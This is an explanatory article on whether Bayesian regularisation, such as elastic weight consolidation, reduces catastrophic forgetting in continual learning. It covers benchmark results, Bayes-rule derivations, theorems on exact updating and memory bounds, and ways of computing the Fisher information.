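# Bayesian regularisation in continual learning: does it reduce forgetting and improve robustness?

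## Forgetting, and how a penalty becomes a prior

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in sequence, usually without access to earlier data. When a neural network that has learned one task trains on another, its performance on the first tends to drop sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss for changing whatever the old tasks rely on. Bayesian regularisation derives this penalty from probability theory. It keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses the distribution learned from old data as prior knowledge when new data arrives. Researchers who favour the approach hope it will reduce forgetting, and often that it will also improve estimates of uncertainty and give some protection against misleading inputs.

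The problem is older than deep learning. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve adding one, then started it on the sums that involve adding two. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer do the first. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had expected in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because training makes many small weight changes whose effects on the old task might mostly cancel out. Those effects do not cancel, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

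A network forgets an old task when it learns a new one because both tasks use the same weights, and a loss computed only on new data does not keep those weights near the values the old task needs. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both when their examples are mixed together. Companies often avoid the problem by retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, which is expensive.

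### Split-MNIST and its three settings

Much of the research uses small, artificial benchmarks, and a popular one is Split-MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split-MNIST divides it into five tasks, in which the network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. The network loses access to each task's training images when it moves on to the next task. After the last task, the experimenter tests it on all five.

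The difficulty of the test depends on what the experimenter tells the network. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with the name of its task, so the network only has to choose between, say, 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the name is withheld, but all tasks share the same outputs, such as "even" and "odd". In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten digits, so it also has to distinguish pairs like 1 and 2 that never appeared in the same task.

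A multi-head network has shared lower layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. The task must be known, because it determines which head to use. Training on later tasks does not change the earlier heads, so only changes to the shared layers can cause forgetting.

Van de Ven and colleagues tested a dozen methods on Split-MNIST in the three settings, with 20 runs each. They used multi-head networks in the task-incremental setting. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for two of those methods and two baselines. Elastic weight consolidation is the best-known penalty with a Bayesian derivation.

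| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replaying 100 stored examples per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Training on all tasks at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

In the class-incremental setting, the unprotected network gets 19.9%, almost exactly what it would score by classifying only the last two digits correctly. Adding the penalty raises this by less than one point. When the network is given the task names, the same penalty nearly matches joint training, but that setting is easy. An unprotected multi-head network already reaches 84.3% there, and five small separate networks, one per task, reach 99.6%. The same pattern appears on Split CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 object classes split into ten tasks. With the penalty, accuracy is 76.3% when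 task names are given and 8.2% in the class-incremental setting, where joint training reaches 49.8%.

A plausible explanation from Van de Ven and colleagues is that a penalty can preserve the boundary between classes 0 and 1 while the network learns the boundary between 2 and 3, but the network doesn't learn to tell 1 from 2 in either step. So a report that a method "prevents forgetting" means little unless we know the setting and whether the network had separate heads.

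### Measuring what a network has lost

Two numbers summarise most experiments, average accuracy and backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave the formulas that later work generally follows. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. With $T$ tasks in all,

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j},\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right).$$

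Average accuracy (ACC) is the final network's mean score across all tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) is the final score on each earlier task minus the score just after training on it, averaged over those tasks. A large negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive value means that learning later tasks improved scores on earlier ones. If a network reaches 98% on its first task, then falls to 60% on it while learning a second task to 96%, its average accuracy is 78% and its backward transfer is minus 38 points.

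Either number can be misleading on its own. A network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed, though the first forgot everything and the other learned nothing new. Backward transfer can look good for a network that never learned much. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of rotated digits, with a single pass over the data. The unprotected network ended with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08; with elastic weight consolidation the figures were 0.55 and −0.19. The penalty gave worse backward transfer, but the figures also imply that the network with the penalty had averaged about 0.73 on each task just after training on that task, against about 0.61 without, so it had more accuracy to lose. With five passes over each task, backward transfer was better with the penalty, at −0.11 against −0.40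 without.

Papers differ in the sign and baseline they use when measuring forgetting. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports backward transfer with the sign flipped, so that lower is better. It also uses average forgetting, which measures the drop from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task.

### From the penalty to Bayes' rule

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $\theta^*$ for their values when training on the old tasks ended. A typical regularisation method learns the new task by minimising

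$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Omega\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data, the matrix $\Omega$ measures how much each weight matters to the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If $\Omega$ is diagonal, the penalty acts like a set of springs, one per weight, stiff where the old tasks are sensitive and slack elsewhere. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced this image along with elastic weight consolidation. If the springs are too stiff, the network retains old knowledge but can no longer learn. Researchers call this trade-off between retaining and learning the stability-plasticity dilemma.

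Nothing in this formula explains where $\Omega$ should come from, or why the penalty should be quadratic at all. Bayes' rule offers an answer to both. Begin with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights before any data. A first dataset $D_1$ turns it into a posterior, the distribution after seeing the data:

$$p(\theta\mid D_1)=\frac{p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D_1)}.$$

The factor $p(D_1\mid\theta)$, called the likelihood, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in $D_1$. Its negative logarithm is the standard training loss for classification, summed over the examples. Now a second dataset $D_2$ arrives. For the two together, Bayes' rule reads

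$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)=\frac{p(D_1,D_2\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D_1,D_2)}.$$

Assume that the datasets are independent given the weights, so that $p(D_1,D_2\mid\theta)=p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(D_2\mid\theta)$. By the first equation, $p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$ equals $p(\theta\mid D_1)\,p(D_1)$. The denominator equals $p(D_1)\,p(D_2\mid D_1)$, and $p(D_1)$ cancels:

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)=\frac{p(D_2\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_1)}{p(D_2\mid D_1)}.$$

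The old posterior now sits where the prior was. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, write the result in logarithms. With the signs reversed, it has the shape of a penalised loss:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)=\underbrace{-\log p(D_2\mid\theta)}_{\text{loss on new data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\bigl(-\log p(\theta\mid D_1)\bigr)}_{\text{penalty}}\;+\;\text{constant}.$$

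The constant is $\log p(D_2\mid D_1)$, which does not depend on $\theta$ and so does not change where the minimum is. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write $\log p(D_2)$ instead, which gives the same best weights. The old data affects the right-hand side only through the posterior $p(\theta\mid D_1)$.

If the old posterior is a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$ with covariance $\Omega^{-1}$, its negative logarithm is, up to a constant, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Omega(\theta-\theta^*)$, which is the quadratic penalty with $\lambda=1$. Where the old data determined a weight precisely, the Gaussian is narrow and the penalty for moving that weight is large. For example, suppose the old task left a single weight at 0 with $\Omega=9$, and the new task's loss is lowest at 1 with curvature 1. The combined loss is then lowest at $(9\times 0+1\times 1)/(9+1)=0.1$, so the weight hardly moves. If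 $\Omega$ were 1 and the curvature 9, the weight would move to 0.9.

Other values of $\lambda$ narrow or widen the Gaussian, and $\lambda=0$ discards the old posterior. Bayes' rule has no such parameter, so researchers who tune $\lambda$ for the best results, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did in their Atari experiments, depart from the strict derivation.

The same step works for any number of tasks:

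$$p(\theta\mid D_{1},\dots,D_t)\;\propto\;p(D_t\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_{1},\dots,D_{t-1}).$$

This recursion is sequential Bayesian updating. Minimising the penalised loss finds only the most probable weights under each posterior. A Bayesian neural network keeps the whole distribution and averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Most of the hoped-for improvements in uncertainty estimates depend on this averaging, which is missing from methods that use the penalty but predict with one set of weights.

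### What the derivation assumes

Independence given the weights requires that, once the right weights are known, the old data $D_1$ provide no further information about the new data $D_2$; the two datasets need not look alike. One setting of the weights must therefore capture everything in the old data that is informative about the new, and Kessler and colleagues take this as a reason to use large, flexible networks. They also note that the recursion suits the domain- and class-incremental settings, where a single likelihood covers every task. The task-incremental setting adds a task label that the recursion does not use, so if a multi-head network forgets little, this may be partly due to its separate heads.

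Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a deep network, so practical methods approximate it and use the approximation as the next prior. Elastic weight consolidation uses a Gaussian based on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights at the old solution, while variational continual learning fits a simple distribution by optimisation. In the survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, Adel (2025) warns that repeating the approximation at every task raises the risk of forgetting, and that the computation needed to update a distribution over every weight grows quickly with the size of the network. Adel also finds very little Bayesian work on class-incremental learning, the setting where penalties do worst. Only one method, Adel's own, meets the survey's strict definition, though looser definitions would admit more.

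The two main alternatives to regularisation are replay and architectural methods. Regularisation discards the old data and keeps a summary of the old tasks as a penalty on the weights. Replay methods keep some of the data, or train a second model to imitate it, and mix these old examples into the new training set. This lets the network compare old classes with new ones directly, which helps explain the 88.8% in the table, but it requires more storage and computing and sometimes compromises privacy. Architectural methods reserve parts of the network for each task, often by adding new ones. In the extreme case of a separate network per task, forgetting is impossible, but the tasks share nothing and someone has to specify which network to use. Combinations are common, such as a multi-head network with a penalty, and some Bayesian methods keep a coreset, a small set of stored examples from earlier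 tasks. Adel describes Bayesian versions of all three approaches, so a good result from a "Bayesian" method is not always evidence that the penalty works.

### Four meanings of robustness

The claim that Bayesian methods make a continual learner more robust could mean four things. The narrowest is that the learner retains old tasks, which backward transfer measures. Retention matters for safety because developers put safeguards into a model by training, and later training can weaken them. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, warns that a small round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can degrade abilities that nobody thought to test, and that even harmless data can compromise safety properties.

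Adaptation is the ability to keep learning as the data changes. The change may be gradual, with no marked boundary between tasks. A fraud detector that has stopped learning will miss new kinds of fraud, even if it still scores very well on last year's cases. Van de Ven and colleagues stress in their 2024 chapter that methods that reduce forgetting often impair new learning. They list quick adaptation and tolerance of noise as requirements separate from avoiding forgetting.

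A model can also receive shifted or unfamiliar inputs after training has stopped, such as blurred photographs, scans from a different hospital's machine, or an object that belongs to none of its classes. Ideally, its accuracy falls slowly and its stated confidence falls with it, so that a person or a backup system can take over when the model is guessing. Research on this problem has been largely separate from research on forgetting. Adel points out that researchers in domain generalisation, who train models to cope with domains absent from their training data, test them only on the new domain and ignore forgetting.

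A model that tolerates random noise may still fail under deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the worst case. One method of attack is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. If the model goes on learning, attackers can also tamper with the data it learns from. *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Bayesian methods are "sometimes" more resistant to adversarial inputs, but acknowledges that current Bayesian systems often do worse than ordinary ones.

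Retention, adaptation and robustness can each improve without the others improving. A network frozen after its first task retains that task perfectly, but it can't adapt to new ones, and it misclassifies the same blurred and deliberately altered images as before. A penalty that holds the weights near $\theta^*$ has a similar effect that grows with its strength, because it preserves the old network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

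## What is proved about exact Bayesian updating

Suppose a computer could hold the exact posterior over a network's weights and update it with each new dataset. Adel presents Bayesian inference as a natural fit for continual learning because it revises beliefs "without completely forgetting" what earlier data taught. The simplest argument for this needs only the recursion from the previous section. Written out for two datasets, it says

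$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)\;\propto\;p(D_2\mid\theta)\,p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The factors can be multiplied in any order, so a learner that receives $D_2$ before $D_1$ ends with the same posterior. This holds for any number of datasets and any way of splitting one dataset. A learner that trains on five tasks one at a time therefore ends with exactly the posterior it would have reached by training on all five together.

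Forgetting experiments usually use joint training on all the data as the upper bound on performance. Exact Bayesian updating would match the Bayesian equivalent of joint training without storing old examples. The intermediate posteriors depend on the order of the datasets, but the final posterior does not favour recent data. This assumes that the datasets are independent given the weights and that every update is exact.

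### The non-forgetting theorem

Order invariance concerns a learner's final state, whereas *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about each update. It defines forgetting without reference to tasks, by considering a learner that trains on its own predictions. Such data contains nothing new to the learner, so training on it should leave the learner's forecasts unchanged on average. If the forecasts do change on average, the update has caused forgetting.

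To make this precise, let $q$ be the learner's current forecast, a probability distribution over the whole sequence of future observations and outputs. Draw an observation from the learner's own predictions, train on it, and repeat until the learner has taken $k$ such steps. (If the model predicts labels but not inputs, the inputs come from elsewhere, for instance a validation set.) Then record the new forecast for everything after those steps. Averaging this forecast over all the ways the simulation could have gone gives a distribution $q_k^*$. The learner is self-consistent over $k$ steps if $q=q_k^*$ for that stretch of the future. Otherwise its propensity to forget is

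$$\Gamma_k=D\left(q\,\|\,q_k^*\right),$$

where $D$ is a measure of the distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two are equal.

A Bayesian learner that initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2. One simulated head raises this to 2/3 and one simulated tail lowers it to 1/3. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1/2. Forecasts of longer sequences also stay the same on average. The probability of two heads in a row starts at 1/3, then rises to 1/2 after a simulated head or falls to 1/6 after a simulated tail, which again averages 1/3.

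Another learner might instead keep a single estimate of the bias and move it a tenth of the way towards each result. An estimate of 0.5 moves to 0.55 after heads or 0.45 after tails, so the forecast for one toss is unchanged on average. But the forecast for two heads in a row rises from 0.25 to an average of 0.2525. This learner does lose old data, because each toss cuts the weight of all earlier tosses by a tenth.

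The theorem states that for an exact Bayesian learner $\Gamma_k=0$, at every time and for every $k$. It rests on five assumptions:

- The learner's probability for the next observation, averaged over its posterior, exists and is finite.
- Each update applies Bayes' rule exactly.
- Forecasts depend on the learner's current state and not on its earlier states.
- The forecast for the whole future is the posterior average of the forecasts that individual weight settings would make.
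- The probabilities are regular enough that integrals can be taken in either order.

The proof for one step is short. Let $p(\theta)$ be the current posterior and $m(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$ the probability that the learner gives to a next observation $x$. Bayes' rule turns $p(\theta)$ into $p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)/m(x)$. Now average the resulting forecast for a future $h$ over simulated observations, each of which occurs with probability $m(x)$:

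$$\int m(x)\int p(h\mid\theta)\,\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{m(x)}\,d\theta\,dx=\int p(h\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The two factors $m(x)$ cancel and the remaining $p(x\mid\theta)$ integrates to one, which leaves the original forecast. By induction, the result extends to $k$ steps. The forecasts of an exact Bayesian learner are therefore a martingale under its own simulations, meaning that the expected next forecast equals the present one.

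None of the assumptions concern the process that generated the data. The theorem therefore holds "even if its model is misspecified", as Sanati and colleagues put it, that is, even if no setting of the weights can represent that process.

Some useless learners also pass the test. A learner that never updates has a propensity of zero and, according to the paper, so does a classifier that reverses all its predictions at every step. Sanati and colleagues leave open whether exact Bayesian updating is the only rule that both passes and learns.

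Older work in statistics suggests how close other rules can come to exact Bayesian updating. Newton's algorithm estimates a mixture of distributions by making a recursive correction after each observation. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), it began as a fast substitute for a Bayesian calculation that nobody could carry out. Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a recursive procedure for mixtures*, showed that its results depend on the order of the data, although its forecast for any single future observation stays the same on average. The coin learner with the one-tenth rule behaves the same way. Stable forecasts of single observations are therefore weak evidence that a learner retains its past, since the full condition is stricter and applies to whole sequences.

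### Why approximations fall outside the theorem

The terms in the proof cancel only if the learner divides by the exact probability with which it generates its simulated data. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace the true posterior with a member of a simpler family, usually a Gaussian, so the terms no longer cancel. Sanati and colleagues say that self-consistency is then "not guaranteed", and infer that these methods forget. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that self-consistency fails, but it is easy to construct cases where it does.

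In a linear model with two weights, each with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, a single observation of their sum with unit noise carries no information about their difference. Exact updating therefore leaves the variance of the difference at 2. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent the sum as better known than the difference. The standard variational fit gives each weight a variance of 1/2, which lowers the variance of the difference to 1 without any evidence about it. This happens whatever value the observation takes, so averaging over simulated observations does not restore the forecast made before the update.

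Sanati and colleagues demonstrate a related failure in linear regression. They give each of three learners the same four data points in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner always ends with the same predictions, but the final predictions of a mean-field variational learner and a point estimate trained by gradient descent depend on the order.

A Gaussian that kept the correlation between the two weights would have been exact in the example above, because the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian. The posterior of a deep network has no such simple exact form, so the theorem does not apply to any practical Bayesian method for deep networks.

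### Exact inference with the wrong model

Kessler and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, with an example simple enough to solve by hand. A learner estimates one number, a mean $\theta$, from observations that arrive one at a time. Data for the first task scatter around −1 and data for the second around +1. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior after each observation $y_t$ is again Gaussian. Write $\mu_t$ for its mean and $\tau_t$ for its precision, the inverse of its variance. Then

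$$\tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\qquad \mu_t=\frac{\tau_{t-1}\,\mu_{t-1}+y_t/\sigma^2}{\tau_t}.$$

With a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior, which favours no value, each observation adds 1 to the precision. After $n$ observations, the posterior mean is exactly the average of the data and the posterior standard deviation is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Kessler and colleagues ran the updates once with 110 points per task and once with 20 points for the first task and 200 for the second. The table gives calculated results for both cases and for a third with 200 points first and 20 second, assuming for simplicity that each task's data average exactly to the true mean. In every case the estimate is −1 after the first task. The errors are for the final estimate and exclude the noise in the data.

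| Points in task one, then task two | Final estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Squared error on task one | Squared error on task two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 110 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, then 200 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 200, then 20 | −0.82 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3.3 |

With equally sized tasks, the learner's estimate ends at 0, which fits neither task. With 20 points around −1 followed by 200 around +1, it ends at $(-20+200)/220\approx0.82$, close to the second task and far from the first. Because updating is order-invariant, the estimate would be the same if the 200 points came first, so it fits the smaller task poorly wherever that task comes in the sequence. Training on all 220 points together also gives 0.82, so sequential updating does no worse than joint training, which has the same problem.

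The standard deviation is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the number of points, not on how well the model fits them. In the second row, the true mean of task one lies about 27 standard deviations from the estimate. An exact posterior can therefore be narrow but far from the true value when the model is wrong, which counts against any general claim that Bayesian updating makes a model's uncertainty well calibrated.

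The model fails because it has a single mean for data that have two. Kessler and colleagues suggest a mixture model, which could represent both. If the learner also knew which task each point came from, it could keep a separate mean for each task, and the same updating rule would converge to −1 and +1 without forgetting either. But someone has to know in advance that two means are needed. The paper points out that confirming a model suits every task requires data from every task, which a continual learner does not have.

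Kessler and colleagues also extend the argument about unequal task sizes to Bayesian neural networks, under strong assumptions. They treat the loss as quadratic, linearise the network around its current weights, and assume that the best weights drift randomly from one step to the next. Each weight's posterior mean is then a compromise between its prior value and a term from the new data, as in the example with one number, and a large new task outweighs a small old one.

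This shows that imbalance can cause forgetting, but not that it always does. If the same value of a weight suits both tasks, a compromise between them harms neither, however unequal their sizes. The assumed drift also widens the prior at every step, which is a mild form of deliberately discarding old data, so some of the forgetting comes from that assumption.

### Lost information and lost performance

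The two papers do not contradict each other, because they define forgetting differently. After its 20 points from task one, the learner in the second row of the table makes forecasts centred on −1. The self-consistency test trains it on data drawn from those forecasts, which pushes the estimate up as often as down and leaves the average forecast unchanged, so its propensity to forget is zero. The real second task then supplies 200 points around +1, a sequence to which the learner had assigned almost no probability, and the estimate moves most of the way to +1.

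Under Sanati and colleagues' test, this is a justified change of belief. The test uses only data that the learner itself generates, and is meant to separate forgetting from success at a task. Kessler and colleagues would call the change forgetting, because the squared error on the first task has risen from 0 to 3.3.

The theorem guarantees only that exact updating preserves information the model can use. The final posterior in this example depends only on the average of the data and the number of points, so a stream of 110 points around −1 and 110 around +1 leaves the same posterior as 220 points around 0. The model has a single mean, so it can't use the fact that the data formed two clusters.

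For someone who needs an old ability to keep working, the relevant definition of forgetting is a loss of performance on the old task. Exact Bayesian updating preserves that performance only to the extent that a single model can do well on both the old and new tasks.

### How much an optimal learner must remember

Even if one model can serve all the tasks, a learner still has to carry enough information from each task to the next. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked how much information a very general kind of learner has to carry.

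The definition of an optimal continual learner starts with a yes-or-no criterion for having retained a task, such as an average loss below some threshold. Each task has a set of weight settings that meet this criterion. A continual learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from a permitted collection, its weights after each task lie in the overlap of all the sets so far. It may carry any other information from one task to the next, including Fisher information or stored examples. The definition also covers Bayesian learners, because the "weights" can be a probability distribution.

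The memory result depends on which weight settings later tasks can distinguish. Two settings are equivalent if they pass exactly the same permitted tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that has passed all the tasks so far. This requires storing less information than all the data, but still a lot.

The proof starts with a learner that has dropped one of the surviving groups. If the permitted tasks are varied enough, as the theorem assumes, some sequence of later tasks rules out every setting outside that group, so the only remaining solutions to all the tasks are ones the learner has dropped. The theorem also assumes that the set of solutions a learner can reconstruct contains only survivors and never grows.

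An exact posterior keeps a probability density for every weight setting, so it discards none that still fit the data. In general, though, it has no fixed size. Elastic weight consolidation and mean-field variational inference both store about two numbers per weight, regardless of the number of tasks. The theorem implies that a fixed-size summary will fail on some task sequences unless it can always represent the set of weight settings that still fit.

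For linear regression, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) showed in *The Ideal Continual Learner* that a learner can avoid forgetting by storing one solution and the directions in which the weights can move without harming any task so far. Each new task can only remove directions, so the storage never grows. A Gaussian posterior that keeps all the correlations between weights holds the same information.

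When a network multiplies two weights together, the solutions no longer lie on a straight line. For example, if a network has output $w_1w_2x$ and its first task requires $w_1w_2=1$, every point on the curve $w_2=1/w_1$ is a solution. If training stops at $(1,1)$, a Gaussian fitted to the loss curvature there describes only the tangent line, $w_1+w_2=2$. Suppose a later task then forces $w_1$ to be 4. The exact posterior still contains the joint solution, $w_2=1/4$, but the Gaussian favours $w_2=-2$, which makes the product −8, so the network fails the first task.

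Finding a joint solution may also be computationally hard. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for a huge class of problems that appear to have none. An optimal learner must find a point in the overlap of two sets whenever they overlap, so it could be used to decide whether they do. Knoblauch and colleagues cite earlier results that this decision is NP-complete for polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions). They conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard whenever the tasks can produce all polytopes as solution sets.

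Their illustration of NP-hardness is weak. It uses a linear model with a cap on each prediction error, so each solution set is defined by linear inequalities, and linear programming can find a point common to all the sets in polynomial time. The sets of good weights for a neural network are far more irregular, so hardness is more plausible there. Even then, NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and a typical sequence of tasks may be easier.

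Peng and colleagues replied that the hardness comes from having to check whether a joint solution exists. Assuming that all tasks share a best solution removes the need for this check, and a learner that carries forward the full set of shared solutions then never forgets. They call this learner "ideal" because nobody can yet build it for deep networks. Their assumption also fails in the example of the two means, where the best values are −1 and +1.

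*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that the memory problem can remain even when all tasks share a solution. Let $k$ be the number of tasks, $b$ the number of bits in one data point, $d$ a measure of how rich the family of candidate rules is, and $\epsilon$ the error allowed on each task. For some families, any learner that sees the tasks once needs memory of order $kdb/\epsilon$ bits, even though a single rule fits every task perfectly and takes only about $db$ bits to write down. In a simplified version of their construction, each early task contains a few examples from its own region, and the learner finds out which region matters only at the last task, so it has to keep nearly all the examples until then.

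The bound applies to all learners, including Bayesian ones, and for these families it rules out any summary whose size stays fixed as tasks accumulate. It does not show that neural networks on ordinary tasks resemble these families. Chen and colleagues also found that making several passes through the whole sequence reduces the memory needed almost to that for one task, with the number of passes growing only as the logarithm of $k/\epsilon$. They take this as encouragement for replay, which also revisits old data.

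Knoblauch and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their own theorems. A method that stores examples can approximately rebuild the old data and look for weights that fit the old and new data together. A penalty method relies on assumptions about the shape of the old solutions and where they overlap with the new ones, and they argue that these assumptions are usually badly wrong. This is consistent with replay's large advantage over elastic weight consolidation on class-incremental Split-MNIST. It remains an interpretation, since neither theorem compares the two approaches and a small store of examples also falls short of perfect memory.

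### From exact updating to trained networks

The non-forgetting theorem shows that forgetting is zero under exact updating. It does not cover approximate updating, so it does not imply that forgetting shrinks steadily as an approximation improves. A better approximation might still miss the one region of the weights that the next task needs, as in the network with two weights. Kessler and colleagues replaced the usual variational approximation with samples from the posterior of a small network and fitted the next prior to those samples, but the network still forgot.

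Self-consistency can at least be estimated for real networks. Sanati and colleagues made up to 1,000 copies of a network partway through training, ran each copy for 40 steps on data labelled by its own predictions, and compared the copies' average predictions with those of the original. Networks trained by gradient descent had a propensity to forget above zero in every setting they tried, including those where the data never changed. In a regression experiment, learning was fastest at a moderate level of forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, convolutional networks forgot more by this measure than logistic regression and classified more accurately.

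A low propensity is therefore a poor target on its own for an ordinary network, though it may mean something different for an exact Bayesian one. Most of these networks were very small, and the paper leaves existing approximate Bayesian methods to future work, so the experiments do not show whether a Bayesian penalty brings a network closer to self-consistency.

*Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Friedman and Meir, 2026) derives upper bounds on forgetting for methods that store no examples. Some of the bounds can be calculated from data and hold for any model and any algorithm. Others apply to Gibbs posteriors, distributions that give a weight setting exponentially less probability as its loss rises. Unlike the non-forgetting theorem, bounds of the first kind can cover a trained network, but they allow some forgetting, and how much they guarantee depends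 on how tight they are for that network.

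## Penalties built from the curvature at the old solution

One way to approximate the old posterior with little extra computation is to train the network as usual, then measure how steeply the loss rises around the final weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses this measurement to set the strength of the penalty on each weight.

### From the posterior to elastic weight consolidation

Let $\theta_A^*$ be the weights after training on task A, and assume that training reached a minimum of $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$. The first step is to expand this function to second order around the minimum:

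$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\text{constant}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_A^*)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta_A^*).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. A density whose negative logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian, and this one has mean $\theta_A^*$ and precision $H$. This is the Laplace approximation, which David MacKay brought to neural networks in 1992. It describes the posterior well near $\theta_A^*$ but may be badly wrong further away.

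The Hessian of a large network is expensive to compute, so the second step replaces it. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, writes the replacement as

$$H\approx N_A F+H_{\text{prior}},$$

where $N_A$ is the number of examples in task A, $H_{\text{prior}}$ is the curvature of the original prior, which EWC ignores, and $F$ is the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predictions react to each weight. Its diagonal entries are

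$$F_{ii}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

evaluated at $\theta_A^*$. The inputs $x$ come from the old data, but the labels $y$ come from the network's own predictions.

A squared first derivative can stand in for a second derivative because the predicted probabilities for any input sum to one. Differentiating that sum twice gives

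$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i^2}+\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]=0.$$

If labels occurred with the probabilities that the network predicts, the average curvature of the loss would equal the average squared gradient, which is the Fisher information. Huszár therefore assumes that the network predicts task A almost perfectly. The Fisher information takes less computation than the curvature and is never negative. With a negative curvature, the penalty would fall as the network moved away from the old solution.

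A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries. The third step keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. The last step adds an adjustable strength $\lambda$, which takes the place of the sample size $N_A$. The loss for task B is then

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^*)^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how well the Fisher diagonal identifies important weights by adding random noise to a network that had learned an Atari game. Noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than equal noise on every weight, so the values are informative. But noise confined to directions that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher information should have done no damage, and it did as much as the unequal noise, so some weights that the penalty leaves free matter to the old task.

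### Computing the Fisher information

The original paper did not specify how to compute $F$, and later work has done it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five methods. The exact method takes every training input and averages the squared gradient over all possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Using only 500 inputs, or drawing one label per input from the network's predictions, reduces the computation. The "empirical" Fisher uses the true label instead. A batched version of the empirical Fisher sums the gradients of, for example, 128 examples before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version, which is probably the most common in published work.

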